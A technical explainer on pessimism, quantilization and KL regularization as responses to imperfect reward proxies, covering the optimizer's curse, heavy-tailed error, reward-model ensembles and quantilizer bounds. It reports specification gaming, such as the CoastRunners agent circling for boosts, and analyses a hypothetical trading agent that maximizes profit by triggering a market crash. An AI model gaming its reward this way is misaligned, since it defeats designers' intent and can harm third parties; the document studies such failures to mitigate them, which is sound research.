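# Pessimism, quantilization and KL regularization as responses to proxy uncertainty

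## Choosing by an imperfect score

Pessimism, quantilization and KL regularization are three ways to limit the damage when an agent chooses actions by a score that is only roughly right. The agent can be a planning program, a trading system or a language model in training, as long as it ranks options by a number that stands in for something its designers want but cannot measure directly. Pessimism subtracts from each option's score a penalty for how uncertain that score is. Quantilization samples at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted source of actions, such as the things people normally do, instead of choosing the single best option. KL regularization lets the agent move away from such a source, with a penalty that grows with the distance.

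Without some such limit, agents find ways to score highly that their designers did not intend. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects cases from machine learning. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled repeatedly to hit the same boost and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over. Goodhart's law describes the general pattern, in which a measure tends to stop being a good one once people or programs aim at it.

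### Why the winner's score runs high

Choosing the option with the higher score tends to select an overestimate, even when each score is right on average. For example, if two options are equally good, each score might be 10 units too high or 10 units too low with equal probability, independently of the other. The higher score is 10 units too low only when both scores are, which happens one time in four. The other three times it is 10 units too high, so choosing the higher score introduces an average overestimate of 5 units.

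*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints Smith and Winkler's figures for normally distributed estimates of equally good options. The winner's score exceeds its true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten, because more options give more chances for a lucky error. The overshoot shrinks when the options differ in true value, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, they originally reported an average overshoot of 0.22, but *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised it to 0.54. Correlated errors also reduce the overshoot, because an error common to all options does not favour any of them. In the two-option case above, the average overshoot is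 zero if both estimates always err in the same direction.

If the scores are unbiased, the winner's score is on average at least as high as its true value. This follows from comparing the winner with the truly best option. The winner's score is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. The winner's score minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option, which averages zero.

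Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that treats each score as noisy evidence and pulls it towards a prior estimate. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the term to them. If the prior is as spread out as the noise, the correction moves each score halfway back to the prior's mean. This removes the disappointment but may not change the choice, because options that share a prior and are equally noisy all shrink in proportion, so the same one still ranks first. The correction also needs probability distributions for the true values and the errors, and Ben-Haim asks where one gets them.

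### Proxy, error and reference policy

The proxy, $U$, is the score that the agent optimizes. True utility, $V$, is what the designers want, and the optimizer does not observe it directly. The proxy error is the difference between them, $X = U - V$, so that

$$U = V + X.$$

An action that scores 80 and is worth 60 has an error of 20. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use these letters for language models, where the proxy is usually a reward model, a network trained on human preferences. Others make the same split under different names. Carey writes true performance as an explicit reward plus an implicit reward, which equals $-X$. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write a measure as a goal plus a discrepancy and give a formula for the correlation between measure and goal. By this formula, if the error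 is independent of true utility and has half the standard deviation of true utility, the two correlate at 0.89 over all options. Among the top-scoring options alone, the correlation can still be close to zero, or negative.

The direction of an error matters a great deal. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a bound on what an agent loses if it takes the option $\hat{x}$ with the highest proxy score in place of the truly best option $x^*$:

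$$V(x^*) - V(\hat{x}) \;\le\; \inf_x\,[V(x^*) - U(x)] \;+\; \sup_x\,[U(x) - V(x)].$$

The first term stays small as long as there is one good option that the proxy does not underrate by much. The second is the largest overestimate among the options. The guarantee can therefore remain useful when the proxy underrates nearly every option, but one greatly overrated option is enough to make it useless.

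A policy assigns a probability to each action. Quantilization and KL regularization both start from a reference policy, also called the base policy or base distribution. In Carey's experiments it is the distribution of human demonstrations, and in language-model training it is the model before optimization on the reward began. An action's density ratio is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly among ten actions and the new policy chooses evenly between the best two. The probability of each of those two rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so its density ratio is 5.

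KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) condenses all the density ratios into one number, the average of their logarithms under the new policy $\pi$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the ten-action case, the sum is $0.5\ln 5 + 0.5\ln 5 = 1.61$ nats, and the eight actions that the new policy never takes add nothing. The sum weights each action's log density ratio by its probability under the new policy, so an action with a huge density ratio adds little if the new policy rarely takes it.

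### Light and heavy tails

How often large errors occur matters as much as their average size. Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2013), in *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*, call the distribution of $X$ heavy-tailed if the average of $e^{\lambda X}$ is infinite for every positive $\lambda$, and light-tailed otherwise. Under a heavy tail, the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The normal and exponential distributions are both light-tailed. An exponential distribution with mean 1 has $P(X > x) = e^{-x}$. The standard heavy-tailed example is the Pareto distribution, or power law. With a smallest value of 0.5 and an exponent of 2, it also has mean 1, and $P(X > x) = (0.5/x)^2$.

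| Threshold | Exponential exceeds it | Pareto exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 time in 148 | 1 time in 100 |
| 10 | 1 time in 22,000 | 1 time in 400 |
| 100 | 1 time in about 10^43 | 1 time in 40,000 |
| 1,000 | never, for practical purposes | 1 time in 4,000,000 |

At a threshold of 5, the exponential and Pareto distributions are hard to tell apart from a modest sample, but they differ greatly far out in the tail. Values above 100 average 101 under the exponential, because it is memoryless, and 200 under the Pareto.

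A heavy tail like this allows one extreme value to dominate an average. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, imagines polling 50 students on their height and their number of Instagram followers. If the heights add up to a surprisingly large total, probably many of the students are a little tall. If the followers add up to 1,025,000, probably one student is a celebrity with about a million. The average is then 20,500 followers, although the other 49 students have about 500 each. Foss and colleagues call this the principle of a single big jump. For the heavy-tailed distributions that occur in practice, a sum of independent draws gets very large essentially only when one of the draws does. Similarly, in $U = V + X$, if the errors have a much heavier tail than true utility, an extremely high score is more likely to come from an extreme error than from an exceptionally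 good option.

A distribution over a finite set of actions has a largest value, so strictly it can't be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count an error as effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well over their range. This looser sense is the useful one here.

### Noisy data and misjudged options

"Heavy-tailed error" can refer to two different things, and the cure for one may do nothing about the other.

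One source of error is noise in the data used to estimate the proxy. Suppose the proxy for each kind of trade is its average profit in past records, which include a few freak gains and losses. A single freak gain can pull that average far from the true value. Wierman's formulas give the width of a margin around the estimate that fails only one time in a million. In units of the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of records, the margin for a plain average is about 3.7 if the data are light-tailed and 1,000 if they are heavy-tailed. Trimming the outliers reduces the heavy-tailed margin to about 36, as does the median of means, which splits the records into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. All these margins shrink as the number of records grows.

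The other is a finished proxy that misjudges a few options enormously. It may have no noise at all, giving the same option the same wrong score every time. Here the tail is in how the error varies across options, not across records. For actions drawn from the reference policy, the proxy's error is nearly always small and very occasionally enormous. Trimming and medians can't help, since each option's score does not vary. This is the error $X$ in Kwa and colleagues' analysis, and the kind that matters most for a powerful optimizer, which searches for exactly the options the proxy misjudges.

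Buckman and colleagues study agents that must learn from a fixed set of records, and they point out that realistic problems have many more policies than there is data to evaluate them. Because the data is noisy, some policies with few relevant records will look excellent by luck, and the agent can't collect more data to correct these overestimates.

### A trading agent with one catastrophic option

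Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilization, illustrated the problem with an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. *New paper* (2015), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reproduces the abstract containing this example.

Suppose the reference policy is the way human traders place orders. Nearly all of their orders are ordinary, with proxy scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and for these the proxy is exactly right, so $U = V$. One order pattern is a "hack". It earns the highest profit, a proxy score of 200, but sets off a crash that does 1,000,000 units of harm, so $V = -1{,}000{,}000$ and $X = 1{,}000{,}200$. Human traders place it by accident with probability one in a million. The expected harm under the reference policy is $10^{-6} \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 1$ unit, and its expected true utility is about $50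 - 1 = 49$. Someone who tested the proxy on 10,000 randomly drawn human orders would have a 99% chance of never seeing the hack and finding no error in the proxy.

An agent that simply maximizes the proxy takes the hack every time. Its density ratio on the hack is 1,000,000, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is $\ln 1{,}000{,}000 = 13.8$ nats. It loses 1,000,100 units compared with the best ordinary order. This is the most that Buckman and colleagues' bound allows, because the bound's first term is $100 - 200 = -100$ and its second is 1,000,200.

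The expected harm under the reference policy is 1 unit, so the expected harm under any other policy equals its density ratio on the hack. For example, a policy that makes the hack ten times likelier does 10 units of expected harm. A policy can gain at most 50 units on ordinary orders, by raising the average from 50 to the maximum of 100. A policy that makes the hack more than about 51 times likelier is therefore worse than the human traders, however well it trades otherwise.

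The hack differs in one respect from the errors in Kwa and colleagues' theory. In that theory, the proxy score can grow without limit, and the bad outcome is an agent that scores extremely high but is no more useful than the reference policy. The hack scores only 200, and nearly all of its error comes from the action's very low true utility, so error and true utility are far from independent. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the dependence between them matters as well as the weight of the tail.

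### Failing gracefully

Each of the three methods assumes something about the errors or the reference policy, and in practice nobody can be sure that the assumption holds. Two quantities describe what happens when it doesn't: how much true utility the method loses compared with what it would have delivered had the assumption been true, and how suddenly that loss grows as the assumption goes from slightly to badly wrong. A method fails gracefully if the loss is small and grows in proportion to the mistake, so that an assumption off by a factor of ten causes about ten times as much harm. It fails ungracefully if it loses nothing up to some threshold and a million units just beyond it, because the people running it would have seen no earlier sign of trouble.

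Caution also sacrifices some value. In the trading example, a method so cautious that it only copies the human traders does 51 units worse than the best ordinary order.

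## Pessimism: subtracting uncertainty from the score

A pessimistic agent works with two numbers for each option: an estimate of its value, and a width that measures how far off the estimate could be. It subtracts the width from the estimate and takes the option with the highest result. With the proxy $U$ as the estimate and $w$ as the width, the agent ranks options by

$$L(a) = U(a) - w(a).$$

If true utility exceeds $L(a)$ with a high stated probability, $L(a)$ is a lower confidence bound.

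Buckman and colleagues illustrate the effect with 1,000 options that each give a reward of either 1 or 0. One option gives a reward of 1 on 99% of tries, and the records contain 10,000 tries of it. The other 999 give a reward of 1 on 1% of tries, and the records contain a single try of each. An agent that picks the option with the highest average reward will almost always pick a bad one. The good option almost certainly failed at least once, so its average is slightly below 1. At least one bad option almost certainly succeeded on its only try, so its average is exactly 1.

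A width fixes this. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent, bounded records can stray from the true mean. For payouts between 0 and 1, $K$ options and $n_a$ records of option $a$, it gives

$$w(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\,n_a}},$$

and all $K$ estimates lie within their widths at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\delta = 0.05$, the good option's width is 0.023 and every other option's is 2.3. The good option's lower bound is then about 0.97, against −1.3 for a bad option that got lucky, so the pessimistic agent chooses correctly.

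Halving a width takes four times as many records, but covering a million options instead of 1,000 increases every width by only 28%. Pessimism changes the agent's choice only if the widths differ between options, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

### What the guarantee requires

Pessimism works because of the bound on an agent's loss that the previous section quoted, which is Buckman and colleagues' Theorem 1. Its proof is short. Let $x^*$ be the truly best option, $\hat{x}$ the option with the highest proxy score, and $x$ any option at all. Then

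$$V(x^*) - V(\hat{x}) = [V(x^*) - U(x)] + [U(x) - U(\hat{x})] + [U(\hat{x}) - V(\hat{x})].$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat{x}$ has the highest score. The last bracket is the proxy's overestimate of the chosen option, which can't exceed the largest overestimate among all options. Since the equation holds for every $x$, choosing the $x$ that makes the first bracket smallest gives the bound.

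The first bracket splits further:

$$V(x^*) - U(x) = [V(x^*) - V(x)] + [V(x) - U(x)].$$

This is how much worse $x$ is than the best option, plus how much the proxy underrates $x$.

No tighter bound of this form is possible. Suppose two options are worth 0 and 1, and the proxy scores both at 1. If the agent breaks the tie in favour of the worthless option, it loses 1, exactly as much as the bound allows. (The paper's appendix breaks the tie the other way, which loses nothing and looks like a slip.)

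The bound is small only if the proxy is right about one good option and does not greatly overestimate any option. The first condition is usually easy to meet, for example by including expert demonstrations in the data. The second is much harder because it applies to all options, including those with almost no data. Buckman and colleagues add that bad policies vastly outnumber good ones in most real tasks. A policy that wins through a lucky overestimate is therefore probably bad.

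A valid lower bound removes the harder condition. Suppose the agent maximizes $L$ and every width is large enough to cover the error in its estimate. Then $L$ never overrates anything, the overestimate term drops out, and

$$V(x^*) - V(\hat{x}) \;\le\; \min_x \big\{\,[V(x^*) - V(x)] + 2\,w(x)\,\big\}.$$

The factor of 2 is there because the estimate may be one width too low before the agent subtracts another. Setting $x = x^*$ shows that the loss is at most twice the width of the best option, however large the other widths are. In the 1,000-option case, this guarantees a loss of no more than 0.046. The corresponding bound for an agent that picks the highest average includes the largest width, 2.3, which makes it uninformative because no loss can exceed 1.

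An agent can also subtract only a fraction $\alpha$ of the width. The bound then contains $(1+\alpha)\,w(x)$ for the good option and $(1-\alpha)$ times the largest width of any option. Increasing $\alpha$ raises the first term and lowers the second, and according to Buckman and colleagues the best $\alpha$ generally lies between 0 and 1.

### Widths from comparisons

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two replies. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of picking one reply over another depends on the difference between their rewards:

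$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}.$$

This model's reward estimates can be badly wrong when data are scarce. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data contain a thousand comparisons of options 1 and 2, but only one of options 1 and 3. Option 3 wins that one comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the reward estimates that make the data most likely place option 3 infinitely far above option 1, because a larger gap always makes the observed result more probable. An agent that maximizes the estimated reward then chooses option 3 and gets a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

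Pessimistic maximum likelihood, which *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) analyses, subtracts a width from each estimated reward:

$$\hat{r}_{\text{pess}}(a) = \hat{r}(a) - \frac{s_a}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the total number of comparisons, and the factor $s_a$ is larger for options that appear in few of them. It is computed from a matrix $G$. Each diagonal entry of $G$ is the share of comparisons that involve that option, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the share that pair the two options. The factor $s_a$ is the length of column $a$ of $(G + \epsilon I)^{-1/2}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The 2023 paper proves that choosing greedily by the plain estimates can fail, but that using the pessimistic estimates is close to optimal if the data cover the right options.

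Zhu and colleagues list two conditions for that result. The data must include the best option often enough, and the reward estimates must stay within fixed limits. The three-option example shows why the limits matter, since subtracting a finite width from an infinite estimate changes nothing. When Zhu and colleagues simulated a similar problem with 60 comparisons, 10 or 20 options and only one random seed, pessimistic maximum likelihood still chose badly, and they suspect this was because the estimates had no limits. They add that neural reward models often have no such limits either, and that exact confidence intervals for them are hard to compute and take a lot of computation.

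Their own method, iterative data smoothing, gradually replaces each recorded label with the model's own prediction during training, instead of using an interval. If a pair is rarely compared in the data, its label drifts to one half before the model has learned much from it, so the two options keep nearly equal rewards. If a pair is compared often, the model learns the real difference before the label drifts.

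### Widths for neural networks

A neural network's score for one reply depends on what it learned from many others, so the number of records of that reply is a poor guide to the score's error. Buckman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody knew how to compute a valid width for neural networks. Researchers have since mostly used ensembles and Bayesian last layers as substitutes.

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same task. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues train five models on the same data with the same settings, varying only the random seed, which changes the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data. The five models should agree where the data determine how good a reply is and tend to disagree where they don't, so their spread serves as the width. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares such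 methods and describes versions that need less compute because the members share one pretrained network and differ only in a small output head or adapter. It takes the members' average as the estimate and a multiple of their standard deviation as the width.

An ensemble's members need an adjustment in training before their scores can be compared. Preference comparisons only reveal differences in reward between replies to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the reward of every reply to that prompt fits the data equally well. Two members can therefore differ by 10 on every reply while fully agreeing on which reply is better. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the lowest or median score across members is then meaningless, and they add a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's rewards towards zero.

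Bayesian last-layer methods need only one network. A reward model turns a prompt and reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of these numbers. The methods keep the embedding fixed and treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain. One common version, the Laplace approximation, starts from a normal prior over the weights and uses the curvature of the training loss to approximate their posterior distribution. This gives a mean and a variance for each reply's reward.

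Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, derive a similar width from the theory of neural bandits. For a reply with embedding $e$, it is

$$w = b\,\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = cI + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top,$$

where the sum runs over all replies in the preference data, $c$ is a small constant that makes $M$ invertible, and $b$ grows with the confidence demanded. For example, suppose embeddings have two numbers, $c = 1$, and all 100 training replies have the embedding $(1, 0)$. A new reply with the same embedding gets a width of about $0.1b$, while a reply with the embedding $(0, 1)$, unlike anything in the data, gets $b$, ten times as much. The matrix $M^{-1}$ needs computing only once, whereas an ensemble of five full models keeps all five in memory throughout training. The theorem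 behind the width assumes an infinitely wide network, which real ones only approximate.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that penalizing each reply separately is more cautious than necessary. A separate penalty can use different worst-case weights for each reply, even though only one set can be correct. They instead look for the single plausible set of weights under which the policy as a whole does worst, and train the policy against that. They prove that this is less pessimistic than a penalty on each reply.

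### Mean, worst case and variance penalty

An ensemble gives several scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ for each reply, but a training algorithm needs one. Coste and colleagues define three ways to combine them.

Mean optimization averages the ensemble members' scores, $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i$. It is not pessimistic, since a single member that greatly overrates a reply can still pull the average up. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score, $\min_i R_i$. It prevents an overestimate as long as at least one member does not overrate the reply, and it has no parameters to tune, but it can be too cautious. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance across members from the average. Eisenstein and colleagues use the standard deviation instead of the variance.

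Suppose five members score reply A at 9, 3, 3, 3 and 2, and all five score reply B at 3.5. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the rules give:

| Rule | Reply A | Reply B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 | 3.5 | A |
| Worst case | 2.0 | 3.5 | B |
| Variance penalty | 0.8 | 3.5 | B |

One member's enthusiasm is enough for reply A to win under the mean, and both pessimistic rules reject it.

### One formula behind the three rules

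For some years researchers chose between these rules by trial and error. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three from one formula. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train a language model on a reward model.) The derivation starts from a probability distribution $p$ over the reward $r$ that a reply deserves. An ensemble or a Bayesian last layer can supply this distribution.

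The derivation imagines an adversary who wants the reply to look as bad as possible. The adversary may replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$, but pays a price $\beta$ for each nat of KL divergence between them. The reply's effective reward is what remains after the adversary has done its worst:

$$\tilde{r} = \min_Q \big\{\, \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p) \,\big\}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $Q(r)$ to zero gives $r + \beta \ln\frac{Q(r)}{p(r)} = \text{constant}$. The best choice for the adversary is therefore

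$$Q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{C}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

which shifts probability from high rewards to low ones. Taking logarithms, $\ln\frac{Q^*(r)}{p(r)} = -\frac{r}{\beta} - \ln C$, so the KL cost is $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[r] - \beta \ln C$. When this is added to $\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[r]$, the two averages cancel and leave

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

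The three ensemble rules follow from it. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the adversary can't afford any change, and $\tilde{r}$ becomes the mean. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score in the ensemble, which is the worst-case rule. If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}] = e^{-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/2\beta^2}$, and the formula reduces to

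$$\tilde{r} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

This is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

When beliefs are not normally distributed, the variance penalty is an approximation that can be too large or too small. Suppose a reply deserves a score of 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, so its mean is 8 and its variance is 36.

| $\beta$ | Adversary's probability of −10 | Exact effective reward | Normal approximation |
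|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 7.60 | 7.64 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 4.40 |
| 0.5 | nearly 1 | −8.85 | −28.00 |

At $\beta = 5$ the approximation is too high, because the variance understates how bad the rare outcome is. At $\beta = 0.5$ it falls below −10, which is lower than any reward possible under the belief. Similarly, the variance penalty gave reply A above a score of 0.8, although no member scored it below 2 and the exact formula with the matching $\beta = 1$ gives 2.87. Variance counts a surprisingly high score as heavily as a surprisingly low one, so one member's 9 greatly increased the penalty.

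Hahami and colleagues also derive an effective reward from a Bayesian argument with no adversary. They get the same formula with the signs reversed, $\beta \ln \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, so uncertainty raises a reply's effective reward. Uncertainty about the proxy therefore does not by itself make an agent cautious. Including the adversary is a choice designers make because they worry more about overestimates than missed opportunities.

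Language-model training usually already penalizes each nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. Hahami and colleagues set $\beta$ equal to the coefficient of this penalty, which fixes $\lambda$ and leaves nothing extra to tune, though they note that the two values need not be equal. With a heavy KL penalty, $\beta$ is large and all the rules come close to the mean.

The formula depends on the belief $p$ being about right, and small ensembles estimate $p$ poorly. For normally distributed scores, the relative error in a variance estimated from $K$ members is about $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$. With five members this is 71%, so a true variance of 10 could easily come out as 3 or 17. The error falls to 47% with ten members and 20% with 51. Finer features of the distribution are even harder to estimate, so Hahami and colleagues recommend the normal form by default and quantile-based rules when the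 belief is heavy-tailed.

They also recommend checking calibration, meaning whether the model's uncertainty matches how often it is wrong. Ordinary training on comparisons works against calibration, because a reply that 51% of people prefer and one that 99% prefer can both get the label "better". Hahami and colleagues suggest collecting degrees of confidence instead of yes-or-no labels and training with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities.

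*RewardUQ* tests calibration by turning the bounds on rewards into bounds on the probability that people prefer one reply to another. It groups these bounds and measures how far the lower bounds in each group lie above the observed frequency. In its experiments, the reward model's size and initialization had the largest effect on performance.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Good calibration on average isn't enough for the guarantee, because Buckman and colleagues' bound requires a valid width at every option the optimizer can reach. If 99% of the widths are valid and the optimizer compares a million options, 10,000 options have invalid widths, and the winner may well be among them. If $L$ overrates one option, the loss can grow by as much as the overestimate, which has no upper limit. A calibration test can't rule this out, since it averages over replies in a test set and doesn't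 cover options outside that set.

For ensembles, the most serious gap is an error that all members share. Split the score that member $k$ gives to an option into three parts:

$$U_k = V + S + E_k.$$

$S$ is the error common to all members, and $E_k$ is the error particular to member $k$. Subtracting one member's score from another's cancels both $V$ and $S$, so the spread depends only on the $E_k$. If a reply is worth 0 and every member scores it close to 50, the spread is small and the penalty is close to zero. The worst-case rule does no better, because the lowest score is also close to 50. Adding more members of the same kind gives a better estimate of the spread but does not change $S$.

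Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors of this kind. They pretrained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out data like the training data. The researchers then used one reward model to pick the best of several sampled replies and scored the winners with the others. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the one that picked the winners gave them much higher scores than models from different runs did. The members of an ensemble that all start from one pretrained model, as Coste and colleagues' do, therefore overrate many of the same replies.

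Ensemble members from different pretraining runs make less similar errors, but they can still share some. Eisenstein and colleagues give an example of a wordy reply that does not answer the user's question, yet every member of an ensemble rates it positively. Members trained on the same people's comparisons can plausibly learn the same error, such as rewarding length, whatever their seeds.

Bayesian last layers have a form of the same weakness. Their width accounts for the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of comparisons, but takes the embedding as given. If pretraining has placed a bad reply's embedding near those of many good replies, $e^\top M^{-1} e$ is small and the bad reply gets a low uncertainty estimate.

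### The trading agent with a width

In the trading example, the best ordinary order scores 100 and the hack scores 200. If every ordinary order has a width of 5, the best one has a lower bound of 95, and the agent takes the hack only if the hack's width is below 105.

If something flags the hack with a width of 150, its lower bound is 50, so the agent always takes the best ordinary order instead and loses nothing. A valid width would have to be at least 1,000,200, the size of the error, but a width of 106 is enough to drop the hack's lower bound below that of the best ordinary order. If nothing flags the hack and it gets a width of 5 like everything else, its lower bound is 195, so the agent chooses it every time and loses 1,000,100 units, the same as an agent with no pessimism.

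The agent always takes the single option with the highest lower bound, so it fails abruptly. Reducing the width from 106 to 104 increases the loss from zero to over a million units.

The models in an ensemble may or may not disagree about a hack. Suppose five reward models learn from 10,000 human orders, which almost certainly include no hack, so their scores for it are extrapolations. If all five have learned that more profit is better, they all score it at 200, the variance is zero, and the mean, worst-case and variance-penalty rules all choose it. If one of the five instead scores it at −50, the mean is 150 and the mean rule still chooses it, but the worst-case score is −50 and the variance penalty is 5,000 at $\lambda = 0.5$, so both pessimistic rules avoid it.

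The people running the agent don't know beforehand whether the hack will be flagged. If it goes unflagged with probability $p$, the agent's expected true utility is $100 - 1{,}000{,}100\,p$. This exceeds the human traders' 49 only if $p$ is below about one in 20,000. A conventional 95% confidence level allows a failure rate a thousand times higher.

The hack's score of 200 is wrong because profit leaves out the crash, so more records of the hack would only shrink the width around the same wrong score. If the error came from noise in the records, a stricter confidence level would remedy it with little added width. By Hoeffding's formula, cutting $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.00005 with 1,000 options increases each width by only 28%.

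## Quantilization: sampling from the best fraction of a reference policy

Quantilization relies on a reference policy whose actions rarely do much harm, and it limits how much more likely any action can become than under that policy. Unlike pessimism, which needs a valid bound on the proxy's error for every option the agent can reach, it needs no estimate of the error in any particular score.

In Taylor's definition, a $q$-quantilizer draws a random action from the top fraction $q$ of the reference policy $\pi_0$, as ranked by the proxy:

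1. Rank the actions by proxy score, highest first.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the actions' reference probabilities, until the total reaches $q$.
3. Choose one of these actions at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities.

If the last action would take the total past $q$, the quantilizer counts only the part of its probability needed to reach $q$. For example, if the reference policy chooses evenly among ten actions and $q = 0.25$, the quantilizer takes each of the best two with probability 0.4 and the third with probability 0.2. With $q = 1$ it copies the reference policy. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, it ends up always taking the best-scoring action the reference policy ever takes.

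The fraction is a share of the reference policy's probability, not of the score. In the trading example, the hack scores 200 and no ordinary order scores above 100, so an agent that sampled from all orders within 10% of the top score would take the hack every time. A 0.1-quantilizer samples from the top tenth of human orders and takes the hack with probability 1 in 100,000.

### The cost bound

Let $c(a)$ be the harm that action $a$ does, which is never negative and which the agent may know nothing about. The quantilizer $\pi_q$ divides the reference probabilities of the actions it keeps by $q$ and drops the rest, so $\pi_q(a) \le \pi_0(a)/q$ for every action. Therefore

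$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] = \sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the reference policy. This bound holds however wrong the proxy is, because the proof makes no assumption about the proxy's accuracy.

With $q = 0.01$, the trading agent chooses among the human orders that score above 99, plus the hack. The hack's probability rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, and the expected harm from 1 unit to 100. These are the largest values the bound allows, because the hack has the highest score. A maximizer, or a pessimistic agent if nothing flags the hack, would do 10,000 times as much harm as the quantilizer.

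The 0.01-quantilizer still does much worse than the human traders on average, with an expected true utility of about −0.5 against their 49. In expectation, it earns about 99.5 units on ordinary orders and loses 100 to the hack. The cost bound limits its expected harm to 100 times that of the human traders, but it doesn't ensure that the gains outweigh the harm.

### The optimality theorem

Taylor also proved that no other policy makes better use of the same allowance. Consider all policies $\pi$ that satisfy

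$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c] \quad \text{for every cost function } c \ge 0.$$

Among these, the $q$-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score. The condition must hold for every cost function, including one that assigns 1 to a single action $a$ and 0 to all others, so $\pi(a) \le \pi_0(a)/q$ for every action $a$. Under this cap, a policy maximizes the expected proxy score by giving the highest-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, as the quantilizer does.

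The theorem suits designers who know almost nothing about the harm except that it is small on average under the reference policy. Designers who know more, for instance that only very large orders can cause a crash, can do better by forbidding those orders and maximizing over the rest.

Carey restates the result as a guarantee about true utility. Suppose that the proxy never underrates an action, and that it overrates the reference policy's actions by at most $k$ on average. Then

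$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[V] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

If the proxy can also underrate actions by up to $c$, the guarantee falls by a further $(1-q)c/q$, because underestimates of some actions can offset larger overestimates of others without changing the average error. Under the same conditions on the error, any other policy whose largest density ratio is $1/q$ has a worst case no better than this guarantee.

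The guarantee disappears for a policy that takes an action the reference policy never takes, because the average error under the reference policy doesn't limit the error on that action. If the actions form a continuum, each action has reference probability zero. Carey points out that an agent that settles on one action then has no guarantee, even if it picks that action using a weighted sum of the proxy and closeness to human demonstrations.

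The assumption about underrating matters too. Carey works out the best guarantee for each combination of limits:

| Largest overestimate | Largest underestimate | Policy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Limited | A quantilizer |
| Limited to $c$ | No limit | Maximizing the proxy (at least $\max U - c$) or copying the reference policy (at least $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U] - k$), whichever is higher |
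| No limit | No limit | Copying the reference policy |

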